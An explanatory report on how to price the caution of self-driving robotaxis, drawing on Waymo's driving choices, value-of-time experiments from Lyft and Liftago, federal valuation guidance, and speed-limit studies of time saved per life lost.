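# The cost of extreme caution in self-driving cars, and how to price it

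## What caution in a self-driving car is, and how it can be priced

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. Its software sets its speed, its gap to the car ahead and when it enters a junction, while its operator decides which roads it may use and on which days it runs. Each of these decisions can lower the risk of a crash, but can also make trips slower or unavailable. Conservative autonomy means setting up an autonomous system to give up speed, coverage or availability in exchange for lower risk. Whether a given amount of caution is worthwhile depends partly on what it costs. Transport departments already have methods for weighing travel time against lives when they decide whether to build a road, and the same methods can be used to price caution.

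### Where caution enters a trip

Axios' *What it's like to ride in a Waymo robotaxi* (2025) describes an ordinary ride with Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The car did not speed or weave, which made the reporter feel safer. Partway through the ride it stopped, and the rear-seat screen showed a message that remote specialists were monitoring the problem. The car was moving again in less than 30 seconds.

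That stop added half a minute to the trip, and the rider could see it happen. Most of the caution in a robotaxi trip is less visible because it sits in settings that apply the whole way. The clearest example is speed. Waymo designed its cars to travel generally no faster than the posted limit, often 65 mph on freeways, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. A lower speed shortens the stopping distance. Waymo (2023) compares cars at different speeds that brake hard for an object in the road after a reaction time of 0.7 seconds. At 30 mph, the car needs 86 feet and stops just in front of the object. At 35 mph, it needs 110 feet and is still travelling at 20.8 mph when it reaches the object. But a mile takes two minutes at 30 mph, about 17 seconds longer than at 35. The rider loses those seconds on every mile and benefits only on the rare mile where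 something is in the way.

Keeping an extra ten metres behind the car in front at 30 mph delays the rider only once, by about three quarters of a second. The gap takes up road space, so the loss falls mostly on the traffic behind.

Yielding delays both the rider and everyone else at the junction. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes how Waymo's cars used to wait and let others go first. In a radio interview about the article, WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said that when a Waymo tied with another driver at a four-way stop, it would always let the other driver go. One San Francisco rider refused to take the cars downtown after sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture. So excessive politeness can make riders avoid some trips altogether,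 as well as slow the trips they take.

Waymo then made its cars less cautious. Chris Ludwick, a product director there, told Bindley that the company had been making them "confidently assertive" because passive cars disrupt traffic, and that it could not have expanded in San Francisco otherwise. The cars will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as most people would. One pedestrian, startled when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front, preferred the earlier caution, which had benefited him but delayed riders and the drivers behind them.

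A company can also keep its cars off roads they find hard. In November 2026 Waymo allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 areas but also lists the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the five with freeways. That month California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways after three of them entered an active closure on Route 101 and another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas, for the second time that year, and kept running on surface streets. This makes little difference to someone crossing a few neighbourhoods,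 but someone going to an airport 25 miles away may lose half an hour or decide against a robotaxi.

Service pauses remove the trip altogether. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during flooding on November 18 (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026) and again five days later, ahead of forecast storms and very high tides (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, so some of those rides would not have happened anyway. Anyone who still had to travel in the storm needed another way to get there, often with a human driver.

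The largest decision of this kind is how much proof of safety a company or regulator requires before launch. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, calculated how many miles a car would need to drive to prove its safety by mileage alone. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, so at 30 mph, showing that a car matches them takes at least 30 million miles. The researchers thought the public would demand a car a thousand times safer, which would take 30 billion miles. By December 2025, Waymo had driven 100 million driverless miles, one three-hundredth of that distance. Any change to the planning software would also restart the count. A late launch hurts people who would have ridden in the meantime, and they are unlikely to complain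 because they have never been in a robotaxi.

### Why zero risk means not moving

A self-driving car cannot drive in traffic under a rule that allows no risk, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain. When a car is in the middle lane of a highway with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides, nothing it does can guarantee that none of them will hit it. Only a ban on entering that position would remove the risk, and since the position occurs on every busy highway, the ban "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

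Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of driving rules proposed as an alternative to requiring zero risk. A car that follows the rules should never cause an accident, and should be careful enough to make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. The rules have to be sound, useful and checkable by proof. Sound rules match how people understand the legal duty to take reasonable care. Useful rules produce agile driving rather than a defensive style that confuses other drivers and blocks the road. A rule can easily be sound but useless. For example, a car that changed lanes only when the gap was so large that nobody else had to adjust would not be careless, but it would never change lanes in dense traffic.

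The rule for following distance makes the trade-off explicit. The rear car must leave a gap *d* large enough that it can still stop if the car in front brakes suddenly:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2B

In this formula, *v* is the rear car's speed, *u* is the front car's speed, and *t* is the rear car's response time. The rear car's maximum acceleration during that time is *a*, the braking it can be relied on to achieve is *b*, and the hardest braking assumed for the front car is *B*. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 mph, with illustrative values of half a second for *t*, 2 metres per second squared for *a* and 4 for *b*. If the front car will brake no harder than 8 metres per second squared, the gap is about 22 metres. If the assumed limit is 6, the gap shrinks to 18 metres, but the guarantee fails if the front car brakes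 harder than that. With no limit, the last term vanishes and the gap grows to 33 metres, the same as if the front car were stationary.

The value of *B* has to be chosen, since it can't be measured like a car's weight. A higher value covers more emergencies but takes up more road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought regulators should set such numbers, because the numbers determine what drivers may assume about each other. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up that extends the rules to systems assisting human drivers, keeps the requirement of usefulness. Neither work gives regulators a way to decide how much usefulness a unit of safety is worth, which is a question for economics.

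### Money values for time, risk and lost trips

The value of travel time is the money a traveller would give up to shorten a journey by one hour. Someone who will pay at most $5 to save 15 minutes values travel time at $20 an hour. The International Transport Forum's 2019 report *What is the Value of Saving Travel Time?* derives the value from the trade-offs people make between time and money, and the hourly figure varies with the traveller and the trip. The transport researcher Phil Goodwin pointed out a weakness built into the usual method, which assigns a low value of time to a low-paid single parent who may be desperately short of time but unable to pay to save any.

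Generalized cost is the fare plus the money value of the time a trip takes. Suppose a robotaxi ride has a fare of $18, and the car arrives after five minutes and drives for 20 minutes. At $20 an hour, the 25 minutes are worth $8.33, so the generalized cost is $26.33. Planners in Denmark and Sweden count a minute of waiting as two minutes in the vehicle, which would raise the generalized cost to $28.

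Consumer surplus is the difference between what a rider would have paid for a trip and what the rider did pay. A rider willing to pay $25 for that $18 trip has a surplus of $7. If the car avoids the freeway and the ride takes 12 minutes longer, the trip is worth $4 less to the rider and the surplus falls to $3. For a rider who would have paid only $19, the slower trip is worth less than the fare, so that rider gives up the robotaxi and loses $1 of surplus rather than $4.

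An external cost falls on people other than the one making the choice. If three drivers wait behind a robotaxi that hesitates at a stop sign, its passenger pays nothing for their lost time. Crashes also impose external costs. Dewees (2016), in *Are Automated Vehicles Coming at the Right Speed?*, notes that insured drivers pay only a small part of the cost of collisions they cause, so they have too little reason to buy or use features that prevent collisions, and even less if those features slow them down.

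It is debatable whether every driver's delay should be counted. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit* (2025) mocks a New York Times passage that listed robotaxis' respect for speed limits as a drawback because it frustrates drivers who like to go slightly faster. Counting those drivers' lost minutes treats time gained by breaking the law as a benefit, but leaving them out ignores a delay that people do feel. The choice can change the total considerably, so analysts should state whether they include those minutes.

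Economists estimate these values in two ways. Revealed-preference studies infer them from choices people make with their own money or time, such as paying a toll to skip a queue. Stated-preference surveys ask people what they would choose, for example between a $15 ride that takes 30 minutes and a $20 ride that takes 20. Real choices are more convincing, but they exist only for options already on sale, while a survey can offer a car that nobody has built and vary one feature at a time. The International Transport Forum recommends surveys as an important source, supplemented by studies of real behaviour.

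Pricing caution also means pricing risk. The value of a statistical life, or VSL, is what people together would pay for small risk reductions that add up to one death prevented. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, the VSL is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the update that took effect in March 2026, sets this value for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department adjusts it for prices and real incomes. Researchers estimate the VSL from ordinary decisions that involve a little danger, such as job choices and consumer purchases, so it does not put a price on a known person. The department assigns comparable values to injuries, which makes it possible to calculate crash harm per mile,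 the money value of the deaths, injuries and damage caused per mile driven.

These two prices put time and safety in the same unit, dollars. At the illustrative $20 an hour, preventing one death is worth as much as saving 710,000 hours of travel, or 81 years.

### The accounting

Caution has a cost only in comparison with something, and the useful comparison is between two settings of the same car, one more careful than the other. Moving to the more careful setting costs riders time on the trips they still take and costs them some trips outright. It delays other people. It leaves some travel with human drivers, who may crash more. Against all this stands the harm that the more careful car prevents:

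cost of caution = riders' lost time + lost trips + delay to others + crash harm on trips that stay with human drivers − crash harm avoided

A positive total means the extra caution does net harm. The terms draw on different bodies of evidence.

| Term | How to value it | Evidence that informs it |
|---|---|---|
| Riders' lost time | Added minutes on trips that still happen, times the value of travel time | Trip times of robotaxis and human-driven cars on the same routes; experiments and surveys on the value of time |
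| Lost trips | Consumer surplus on the trips riders give up | Bookings and fares; surveys of mode choice, the decision between ways of travelling |
| Delay to others | Minutes lost outside the car, times the value of travel time | Traffic measurements and simulations |
| Crash harm on trips that stay with human drivers | Miles that stay with human drivers, times the extra crash harm per mile | Studies of where travellers go when one mode gets worse; crash rates by mode |
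| Crash harm avoided | Miles the robotaxis still drive, times the fall in crash harm per mile | Changes in speed limits; crash records before and after a change in driving style |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares about 50 million driverless miles with some 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places over the same period. This comparison measures the gap between robotaxis and human drivers, so it belongs in the row for trips that stay with human drivers. It cannot show what a robotaxi gains from driving 5 mph slower than it otherwise would. Measuring that requires comparing two versions of the robotaxi or using evidence from human drivers whose speed changed.

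An analyst can also count the same loss twice. A rider who gives up on the robotaxi belongs under lost trips, not lost time. Analysts rarely know how much surplus each such rider loses, but if the losses are spread evenly between zero and the full rise in generalized cost, the average is half the rise, or $2 when the rise is $4. Riders may also have considered their own crash risk when choosing how to travel, in which case their surplus already includes some of the crash harm. Dewees gives reasons to think they consider only part of it, since drivers may underestimate the risk of a crash and do not pay for most of the damage.

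Each form of caution affects these terms differently. A lower speed mainly adds to riders' lost time, and a longer following distance mainly delays others. A storm pause adds nothing to lost time, because nobody rides. Its losses are the lost trips and the harm done by whatever replaces them. A postponed launch causes the same kinds of losses for months or years, and the crash harm it avoids is whatever the unready cars would have caused. The halving shortcut fails for both pauses and postponed launches because there is no modest price rise to halve. Riders lose the whole surplus, so the analyst has to estimate the most they would ever have paid.

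## Experiments and surveys on what an hour of travel is worth

Any error in the value of travel time leads to an error in the estimated cost of caution. Some of the best recent evidence comes from ride-hailing apps, where customers see a price and a pickup time and decide whether to accept them. These customers are also likely to ride in robotaxis. But their choices show what they will pay to avoid waiting for a car, and much of the delay from a cautious robotaxi falls on riders already in the car.

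### The Lyft experiments

*The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) analysed two experiments in which the ride-hailing company Lyft changed the prices or pickup times in its app. Together the experiments covered 13 US cities, 3.7 million customers and 14.8 million sessions. A session starts when a customer opens the app and ends with a trip or after 30 minutes without activity.

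In December 2015, Lyft began an eight-week trial in nine cities. It randomly assigned about 720,000 customers to six groups, which combined a normal or longer wait with a low, normal or high price. Lyft lengthened waits by removing the nearest drivers from a customer's list, which raised the average wait from 3.1 minutes to about 4.6. It changed prices by adjusting the multiplier that raises fares when demand is high. Completed rides cost about 2.5 percent more in the high-price groups and 2 percent less in the low-price groups.

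Random assignment matters because prices and waits both rise when many people want a ride at once. Customers may also be more eager to travel at those times, so anyone who simply compared busy and quiet evenings would mistake their eagerness for indifference to price.

The calculation uses elasticities, which are the percentage changes in demand that follow a one percent change in price or time:

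value of time = (wait elasticity ÷ price elasticity) × (average fare ÷ average wait)

Each 1 percent increase in wait time cut ride requests by 0.0427 percent, and each 1 percent increase in price cut them by 0.5942 percent. The ratio of the two is 0.0719, so a 1 percent longer wait reduced requests as much as a price increase of about 0.072 percent. Customers in the control group paid $13.83 and waited 3.08 minutes on average, or $4.49 of fare per minute of waiting. Multiplying $4.49 by 0.0719 gives a value of about 32 cents per minute of waiting, or $19.38 an hour with unrounded inputs, in 2015 dollars.

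The 95 percent confidence interval runs from $16.71 to $22.19, which is fairly narrow considering how little customers reacted to waiting. A 50 percent longer wait reduced requests by only about 2 percent, which makes sense if the extra minute and a half was worth around 50 cents on a $14 ride.

The value of an hour varied considerably between situations. It was above $24 in weekday rush hours and around $18 at weekends. It was 20 percent higher in city centres than in suburbs, and it was $26.56 when it snowed, compared with $19.04 in dry weather. Lyft did not assign people to travel in snow or at rush hour, so some of these gaps may come from differences in who travels at those times.

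In spring 2017 Lyft tested longer delays. In randomly chosen small areas and hours across ten metropolitan regions, it added at least 60, 150 or 240 seconds to the wait without changing prices. The overall wait elasticity was again 0.043, but customers became more sensitive as the delay grew. For a three-minute starting wait, the elasticity was 0.026 with the smallest addition and 0.066 with the largest. For a ten-minute starting wait, it was between 0.230 and 0.289. When Goldszmidt and colleagues combined these results with the price responses from the earlier trial, the value of time was highest for the longest added wait.

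If customers facing a ten-minute wait had the same average fare and the same response to price as everyone else, those elasticities would imply a value of $32 to $40 an hour. The lowest elasticity for a one-minute wait, 0.005, would imply only $7 an hour. These figures are rough because places with long waits differ from places with short ones, but they suggest that customers would pay more to avoid a minute added to a long delay than a minute added to a short one.

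The main weakness for pricing caution is that Lyft varied how long people waited, not how long they rode. Goldszmidt and colleagues assume that a minute of either is worth the same. Testing this would require randomly adding the same delay to either the wait or the ride, and they write, "Such a study does not exist." They thought their estimate might be too low for less comfortable situations such as gridlock, since a customer waiting at home can answer messages or finish getting ready. Transport planners usually assume that waiting is worse than riding. If the planners are right, $19.38 is too high for time in the car.

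A smaller worry is that people who open a ride-hailing app may be in more of a hurry than other travellers. The most frequent users, who presumably open it for everyday trips too, valued their time about 20 percent less than the full sample did, though the difference was not statistically significant. Reweighting the customers to resemble the US population did not meaningfully change the estimate.

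Studies without experiments can produce very different numbers. Goldszmidt and colleagues mention a 2019 model by Castillo that put the value of time for Uber riders in Houston at about $2 a minute, six times their own Lyft figure. Castillo had to infer riders' preferences from the fares and waits that Uber happened to offer. Random assignment makes the Lyft figure more reliable, at least for short waits in large American cities.

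### Cab auctions in Prague

*Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) studies Liftago, an app for licensed taxis in Prague. When a rider requests a trip, Liftago contacts a few nearby drivers, usually four, and each driver who wants the job bids by choosing a tariff. The rider then sees each offer's total price, pickup time, car type and driver rating, and can pick one or decline them all.

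When taxis bid for a rider's trip, the trade between money and time is unusually easy to see. Suppose one taxi costs $9 and will arrive in nine minutes, and another costs $10 and will arrive in five. If they are otherwise alike, a rider who takes the second pays $1 to save four minutes, which implies a value of at least $15 an hour. In data on 1.9 million requests and 5.2 million bids between September 2016 and June 2018, 58 to 70 percent of auctions offered riders a choice between a cheaper taxi and one that would arrive sooner, depending on the time of day.

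The researchers fitted a model in which an offer becomes less attractive as its price or wait increases, with the strength of each effect varying from rider to rider. The value of time is the effect of waiting divided by the effect of price. If an extra minute puts a rider off as much as an extra 23 cents, that rider's time is worth about $14 an hour. Drivers may bid more when they know demand is strong, which would make riders look less sensitive to price than they are. The researchers therefore relied on lasting differences between drivers. Some consistently bid high and others low, and which of them is near a rider is close to chance.

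The average value was $13.21 an hour in the paper's introduction and $14.05 in its detailed results, a difference too small to matter here. Both are well above the average wage in Prague at the time, about $9.50 an hour. But taxi riders earn more than most people, and those who answered the platform's survey reported earning $15.23 an hour on average. Riders therefore valued their time at roughly 90 percent of their wage. The Lyft estimate was about 75 percent of the average after-tax wage. Dizikes (2025), in *If time is money, here's one way consumers value it*, reports the researchers' caution that their figure depends on the setting.

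The study's main contribution is showing how much individuals differ. Because many riders used Liftago repeatedly, the researchers could estimate each one's value of time. The top quarter valued time about 3.5 times as highly as the bottom quarter. Riders who cared a lot about waiting and little about price valued an hour at $22.76 on average, compared with $4.91 for those with the opposite preferences. Averages varied much less by time of day, from $12.50 in the evening to $16.09 in the late morning and early afternoon.

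If time in the car is worth the same as time spent waiting, a 12-minute detour costs someone in the first group $4.55 and someone in the second 98 cents. Impatient riders are the most likely to give up on a slow robotaxi, so a company that estimated the value of time only from its remaining customers would get too low a figure and underestimate the cost of its caution. A better sample is everyone who considers a ride, including those who decline it. Liftago's data include the requests in which riders rejected every offer.

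Like the Lyft experiments, the auctions measure the value of waiting time. All the offers for a given request are for the same journey, so they don't show what a rider would pay for a faster one.

### Official values, and the extra cost of waiting and uncertainty

Governments need a value for time in the vehicle because that is what a new road usually saves. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2025) sets the value of an hour as a percentage of hourly income, and it also applies to safety rules that slow people down. For personal trips, the value has been half the wage. Goldszmidt and colleagues recommend 75 percent of the average after-tax wage when no local estimate exists.

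Caltrans, California's transport department, lists the federal values in 2024 dollars. An hour is worth $21.80 per person for local personal travel and $28.20 for personal travel between cities. Analysts should double the value for time spent waiting, so an hour of waiting is worth $43.60 for a local trip. Each extra minute therefore costs a local traveller 36 cents on the road or 73 cents waiting at the kerb, and costs two riders in one car twice as much.

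US consumer prices rose by about a third between 2015 and 2024, so the Lyft estimate comes to about $26 an hour in 2024 dollars. That is above the federal value for riding but below the federal value for waiting. An analyst who applied the federal waiting value to robotaxi pickups would price each minute about 70 percent higher than Lyft's customers appeared willing to pay.

The likely reason is that the doubling rule comes mostly from public transport, where people often wait outdoors for a bus that may be late. Wardman, Murphy and Ojeda-Cabral (2026), in *Value of time multipliers for walk time, wait time, service headway*, reviewed 2,872 multipliers from 606 studies in 52 countries, published between 1963 and 2023. A multiplier is the number of ordinary minutes in the vehicle that one minute of another kind is worth. For walking and waiting, the evidence supports 1.75 if analysts give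 more weight to real choices and 1.5 if they favor surveys, instead of the customary 2. At the federal rate, that makes waiting worth $38 or $33 an hour. Real choices almost always produced larger multipliers than surveys did, so people may underestimate how much they dislike waiting when they only imagine it.

If the Lyft figure of $26 an hour is the value of waiting time, and waiting time is valued at 1.5 to 1.75 times riding time, then riding time is worth about $15 to $17 an hour, less than the federal $21.80. This estimate is shaky because the multiplier is based on waits at bus stops and may not apply to someone waiting at home with a phone. Still, it shows that $26 should not be treated as a minimum for the value of an hour in the car.

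Delays also cost more when people cannot predict them. Suppose one car always takes 20 minutes for a trip, while another takes 15 minutes nine times out of ten and 65 minutes the tenth time. Both average 20 minutes, but someone with a train to catch would prefer the first. Economists often price the difference with a reliability ratio, the value of one minute of standard deviation (a measure of how much trip times vary) divided by the value of one minute of average travel time. The unpredictable car has a standard deviation of 15 minutes. With an illustrative ratio of 0.5, its unreliability is equivalent to adding 7.5 minutes to every trip, or about $2.70 at the federal rate.

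The Lyft experiments did not measure this cost, which national studies estimate mainly from surveys. In Britain, the Department for Transport commissioned a survey in 2014 that gave car travellers three sets of choices. One set traded time against money, another added reliability, and the third added congestion instead. Significance's *Value of Travel Time in the Netherlands 2022* (2023), the Dutch national study, also values reliability separately from average travel time. Wardman and colleagues' results support the multipliers that governments already use for late arrival, but suggest refining those for reliability and congested traffic.

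An analyst should price an unexpected delay either by how late the rider arrives or by how much trip times vary, because using both for the same trips would count the same loss twice.

### Does an hour cost less when nobody has to drive?

In principle, saving an hour of travel is worth what the traveller could do with it elsewhere, minus the value of the hour on the road. Suppose someone values an hour at home at $18 and dislikes driving enough to count an hour of it as a $4 cost. That person would pay up to $22 to avoid an hour of driving. If they could read or sleep in the back seat instead, and valued that at $6, they would pay only up to $12 to avoid the hour. *Automation and the Value of Time in Passenger Transport* (2019), a discussion paper from the International Transport Forum, covers this argument for expecting automation to make travel time less costly. If the argument is right,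 slow and careful driving costs a robotaxi rider less than it would cost someone driving a car at the same speed.

The evidence supports a lower value of saving travel time in self-driving cars that people own, but is much weaker for robotaxis. *Understanding the value of autonomous vehicles* (Huda, Currie and Kamruzzaman, 2023) combined the results of 24 studies. On average, saving an hour of travel was worth 17.3 Australian dollars in a conventional car and 12.1 in a private self-driving car, which is 30 percent less. In a shared self-driving car, the category closest to a robotaxi, it was worth 19.4, or 12 percent more than in a conventional car.

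A few very high estimates raise the average for shared self-driving cars. The median estimate for these cars was 12.3 Australian dollars, close to the 11 for private self-driving cars, and the gap between shared self-driving cars and conventional cars was not statistically significant. In the American studies, the averages for the two were close, at 28.6 and 27.1. The pooled evidence therefore gives no good reason to expect the cost of time in a robotaxi to be much different from that in an ordinary car.

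The estimates also depend heavily on how researchers asked the question. Of the 24 studies, 23 surveyed people about a vehicle they could not yet use, and one gave people a conventional car with a chauffeur. When surveys described a private self-driving car as being like a chauffeur-driven one, the average value of time was 36 percent lower than when they called it self-driving. Passengers are equally free to do other things in both cases, so part of the difference probably comes from unease about the technology. For private self-driving cars, studies with more than 500 respondents averaged 21.1 Australian dollars an hour, compared with 12.1 for studies with 100 or fewer, and the researchers could not explain why.

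Some individual studies find that travel time is clearly more costly to people in a driverless car than in a car they drive themselves. *Would being driven by others affect the value of travel time* asked 502 Americans to choose between driving their own car and taking a ride-hailing service. Their answers suggested that being driven could make travel time considerably less costly. But when the service had no driver, the cost of travel time was 15 percent higher than in their own car, which the researchers attributed to unfamiliarity and discomfort with the technology. *Impact of trust and travel experiences on the value of travel time* (2021) also found that people's attitudes significantly affected how costly they considered time in automated vehicles.

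What riders do with the time also matters. Schoettle and Sivak surveyed people in the United States, Britain and Australia, and 41 percent said they would keep watching the road, while 30 percent expected to read, sleep, text or do something similar. Only 5 percent said they would do anything productive. A city robotaxi trip may be too short to settle into work, and reading in a car that keeps stopping and turning makes some people sick.

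The closest evidence to real robotaxi riders comes from a Dutch experiment reported in *Use of travel time in a shared automated vehicle* (Öztürker, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 104 participants took two rides through city traffic in a car that appeared to be driverless. A hidden driver was in control, because most European countries do not yet allow driverless services, but 74 percent of them believed the car was driving itself. Participants worked on one ride and relaxed on the other while cameras recorded how absorbed they were. Before and after the rides, they answered a survey about choosing between the shared driverless car, an ordinary car, public transport and a bicycle.

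Before the rides, participants would have paid more to shorten a trip in the driverless car than one in a conventional car or on public transport. Afterwards, that amount fell for driverless trips on which they would work. This suggests that some of the high values in earlier surveys came from nervousness about a car people had never tried, and that regular robotaxi riders may be willing to pay less to save time. But that drop was for trips spent working, and few riders may work on a ten-minute trip. The amounts after the rides also came from survey answers, not from fares that participants paid.

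Unexpectedly, participants in the experiment who managed to concentrate fully during the rides came away with a higher value of time in ordinary cars, possibly because they saw what they were missing when they had to drive. People who already take taxis or Ubers don't drive, so switching to a robotaxi does not free up any time for them. Any change in their value of time has to come from something else, such as privacy or a smoother ride. Paying more or waiting longer for a robotaxi shows that a rider likes something about it, but not what each minute on board costs them.

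A robotaxi company could find out by quoting some randomly chosen riders a longer pickup time and others an equally longer ride, while varying the fare separately. Until then, it is reasonable to start with the federal figure of $21.80 an hour and apply the two average differences from the 24 studies. A 30 percent reduction gives about $15, and a 12 percent increase gives about $24.

### Which value fits which delay

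The table gives a starting value for each type of delay and a range for checking whether the answer changes. All amounts are per rider, in 2024 dollars.

| Delay | Starting value per hour | Range to test |
|---|---|---|
| Longer wait for pickup | $26 | $22 to $44 |
| Slower driving | $22 | $15 to $24 |
| Detour that the rider knows about when booking | $22 | $15 to $24 |
| Unexpected stop or stranding | $44 | $33 upwards |

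For pickups, the Lyft estimate is a better starting point than the federal waiting value because it comes from people choosing whether to order a car. The range runs from the lower end of the Lyft estimate's confidence interval, adjusted for inflation, to the doubled federal rate. Higher values fit better when riders have to stand outside or the wait is already long. Five extra minutes of waiting cost about $2.15 at the starting value and $3.65 at the federal rate.

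Slower driving adds small, predictable amounts of time. Driving at 30 mph instead of 35 adds 17 seconds a mile, which costs a rider about 10 cents (between 7 and 12), or about 50 cents on a five-mile trip. Lyft's customers reacted less per second to short additions of time than to long ones, so the true cost may be lower. Official practice is to count every second at the same rate, and a consistent analyst would also count every small reduction in crash risk.

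The same hourly value suits a detour, though the delay is larger. Twelve extra minutes to avoid a freeway cost $4.36 at the federal rate. Nothing needs to be added for unreliability, because the app shows the longer arrival time before the rider books. The generalized cost should also include any extra fare for the longer route. The low end of the range is more plausible here than for slow driving, because the added minutes come in one block that the rider could use for something.

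Being stranded is different because the rider does not know how long it will last. When a car stops in the road to wait for help, the rider is waiting rather than traveling, so the doubled federal rate is a sensible minimum for most cases, and 1.5 times the ordinary rate is a low one. At the doubled rate, a half-minute pause costs 36 cents and a 40-minute breakdown costs $29, which is more than many city fares. The Lyft results suggest that later minutes cost more than earlier ones. Hourly values also exclude separate losses, such as the price of a new ticket if the rider misses a flight.

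Rare breakdowns also affect trips on which nothing goes wrong. If one ride in 500 ended in a 40-minute stranding, the average direct cost would be only 6 cents a ride. But a rider who knows about the risk may leave ten minutes early for every appointment. Wardman and colleagues call for new guidance on displacement time, the cost of travelling earlier or later than one would like. Even at $5 an hour, leaving ten minutes early costs 83 cents, about 14 times the average direct cost of strandings per ride.

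## What speed limit changes show about trading time for safety

To price caution, an analyst needs both a price for an hour of travel and an estimate of how much harm people avoid by going slower. That estimate is hard to get by experiment because no researcher may tell randomly chosen drivers to speed. A change in a speed limit comes close to that experiment, because drivers on the affected roads slow down or speed up from a known date while similar roads keep the old limit. Researchers can then use speeds from traffic counters and crashes from police records to work out how many hours travellers gained for each extra death, or lost for each death avoided.

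Analysts need roads where the limit stayed the same for comparison, because deaths also rise and fall with the weather, the economy and the safety of new cars. If deaths fall by 20 percent where the limit dropped and by 5 percent where it didn't, they credit the lower limit with about 15 percentage points of the fall. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if both groups of roads would have followed the same trend without the change.

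### Hours saved per life lost

Congress capped speed limits at 55 mph across the United States in 1974 to save oil. In 1987 it let states raise the limit to 65 mph, but only on rural interstates. Most eligible states did so, while seven in the Northeast kept 55. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004) compared speeds and deaths by state and type of road before and after the change. Drivers in the adopting states sped up by about 2.5 mph, or 4 percent, but fatality rates rose by about 35 percent.

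These figures imply a rate of exchange between time and lives. Over 100 million miles, speeding up by 2.5 mph from an illustrative 61 mph saves about 64,500 hours. If 1.5 people would have died over that distance at the old speed, a 35 percent increase adds 0.525 deaths, so about 123,000 hours are saved per extra death. Ashenfelter and Greenstone estimated 125,000 hours, a little over 14 years, from actual data for 21 states. Valued at the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of about a third.

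They read the $1.54 million as an upper bound on the value of a statistical life (VSL). A state that raised its limit must have valued the hours it gained at least as much as the lives it lost:

hours saved × value of an hour ≥ extra deaths × VSL

Dividing the value of the hours saved by the number of extra deaths gives the maximum possible VSL. The VSL could be much lower, because a state that valued a life at $500,000 would have accepted the same trade even more readily. Ashenfelter and Greenstone also modelled why some states were more likely than others to adopt the higher speed limit, to try to estimate the VSL itself. The estimates were generally below $1.54 million but very imprecise.

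The ceiling is valid only if state governments knew roughly what they were trading and acted on their citizens' behalf. Unlike a rider who pays $2 for an earlier taxi, a legislature trades other people's time and safety. The hours-per-life figure is more reliable than the VSL because it depends on what happened on the roads, not on why the states acted.

Van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, adjusted the ceiling for inflation and for an average of about 1.7 people per vehicle, which brought it to $3.28 million in 2006 dollars. That works out to roughly 212,000 hours of people's time saved for each extra death. At the current federal value of $28.20 an hour for travel between cities, those hours would be worth about $6 million, less than half of the current federal VSL of $14.2 million. At these values, the higher limits would have been worthwhile only if they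 had saved more than twice as much time per death.

### Why drivers gained and society lost

Comparing New Jersey with Iowa can confuse the effects of the speed limit with other differences between the states. Van Benthem therefore compared roads within California, Oregon and Washington. All three raised the limit on rural interstates in 1987, and California and Washington raised limits further after Congress repealed the national cap. Many non-interstate rural highways of similar design kept the 55 mph limit. He also used hourly speed readings, records of every reported crash in Oregon and Washington, air pollution measurements, and birth records from California.

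Raising the speed limit by 10 mph increased actual speeds by 3 to 4 mph. Average speeds and the speeds of faster drivers rose by about the same amount, so most drivers seem to have kept pace with traffic. Crashes rose by 9 to 15 percent and fatal crashes by 34 to 60 percent. Crashes also became more severe on average. In the main estimate for Oregon and Washington, fatal crashes rose by 44 percent, crashes with incapacitating injuries by about 24 percent, and crashes that only damaged property by 13 percent.

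The results were similar when van Benthem compared only rural and urban stretches of interstate, and when he left out the most dangerous of the roads whose speed limits hadn't changed. He found no clear sign that drivers had moved to the faster roads. Fatal crashes are rare, so the estimates vary a lot from year to year. The states had also destroyed or never collected some useful records.

Van Benthem then separated the costs that drivers bear from the costs they impose on others. A driver who goes faster saves time, pays for extra fuel and faces a higher risk of injury. Other people bear the pollution and much of the damage from collisions. He treated a death in a single-vehicle crash as a cost to the people in that vehicle, unless the victim was a pedestrian, and split the cost of a two-car collision equally between the drivers. He valued time at the average after-tax wage of $15.37 an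 hour.

For each set of costs, he calculated the VSL at which the higher limit would break even. The higher limit is worthwhile only for someone whose VSL is below that figure.

| Costs counted | Break-even VSL (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Costs borne by the driver | $6.02 million |
| All deaths in crashes | $5.08 million |
| The above, plus non-fatal crashes | $3.70 million |
| The above, plus fuel and climate damage | $2.78 million |
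| The above, plus harm to fetuses and infants from pollution | $1.96 million |
| The above, plus harm to adults from pollution | $0.87 million |

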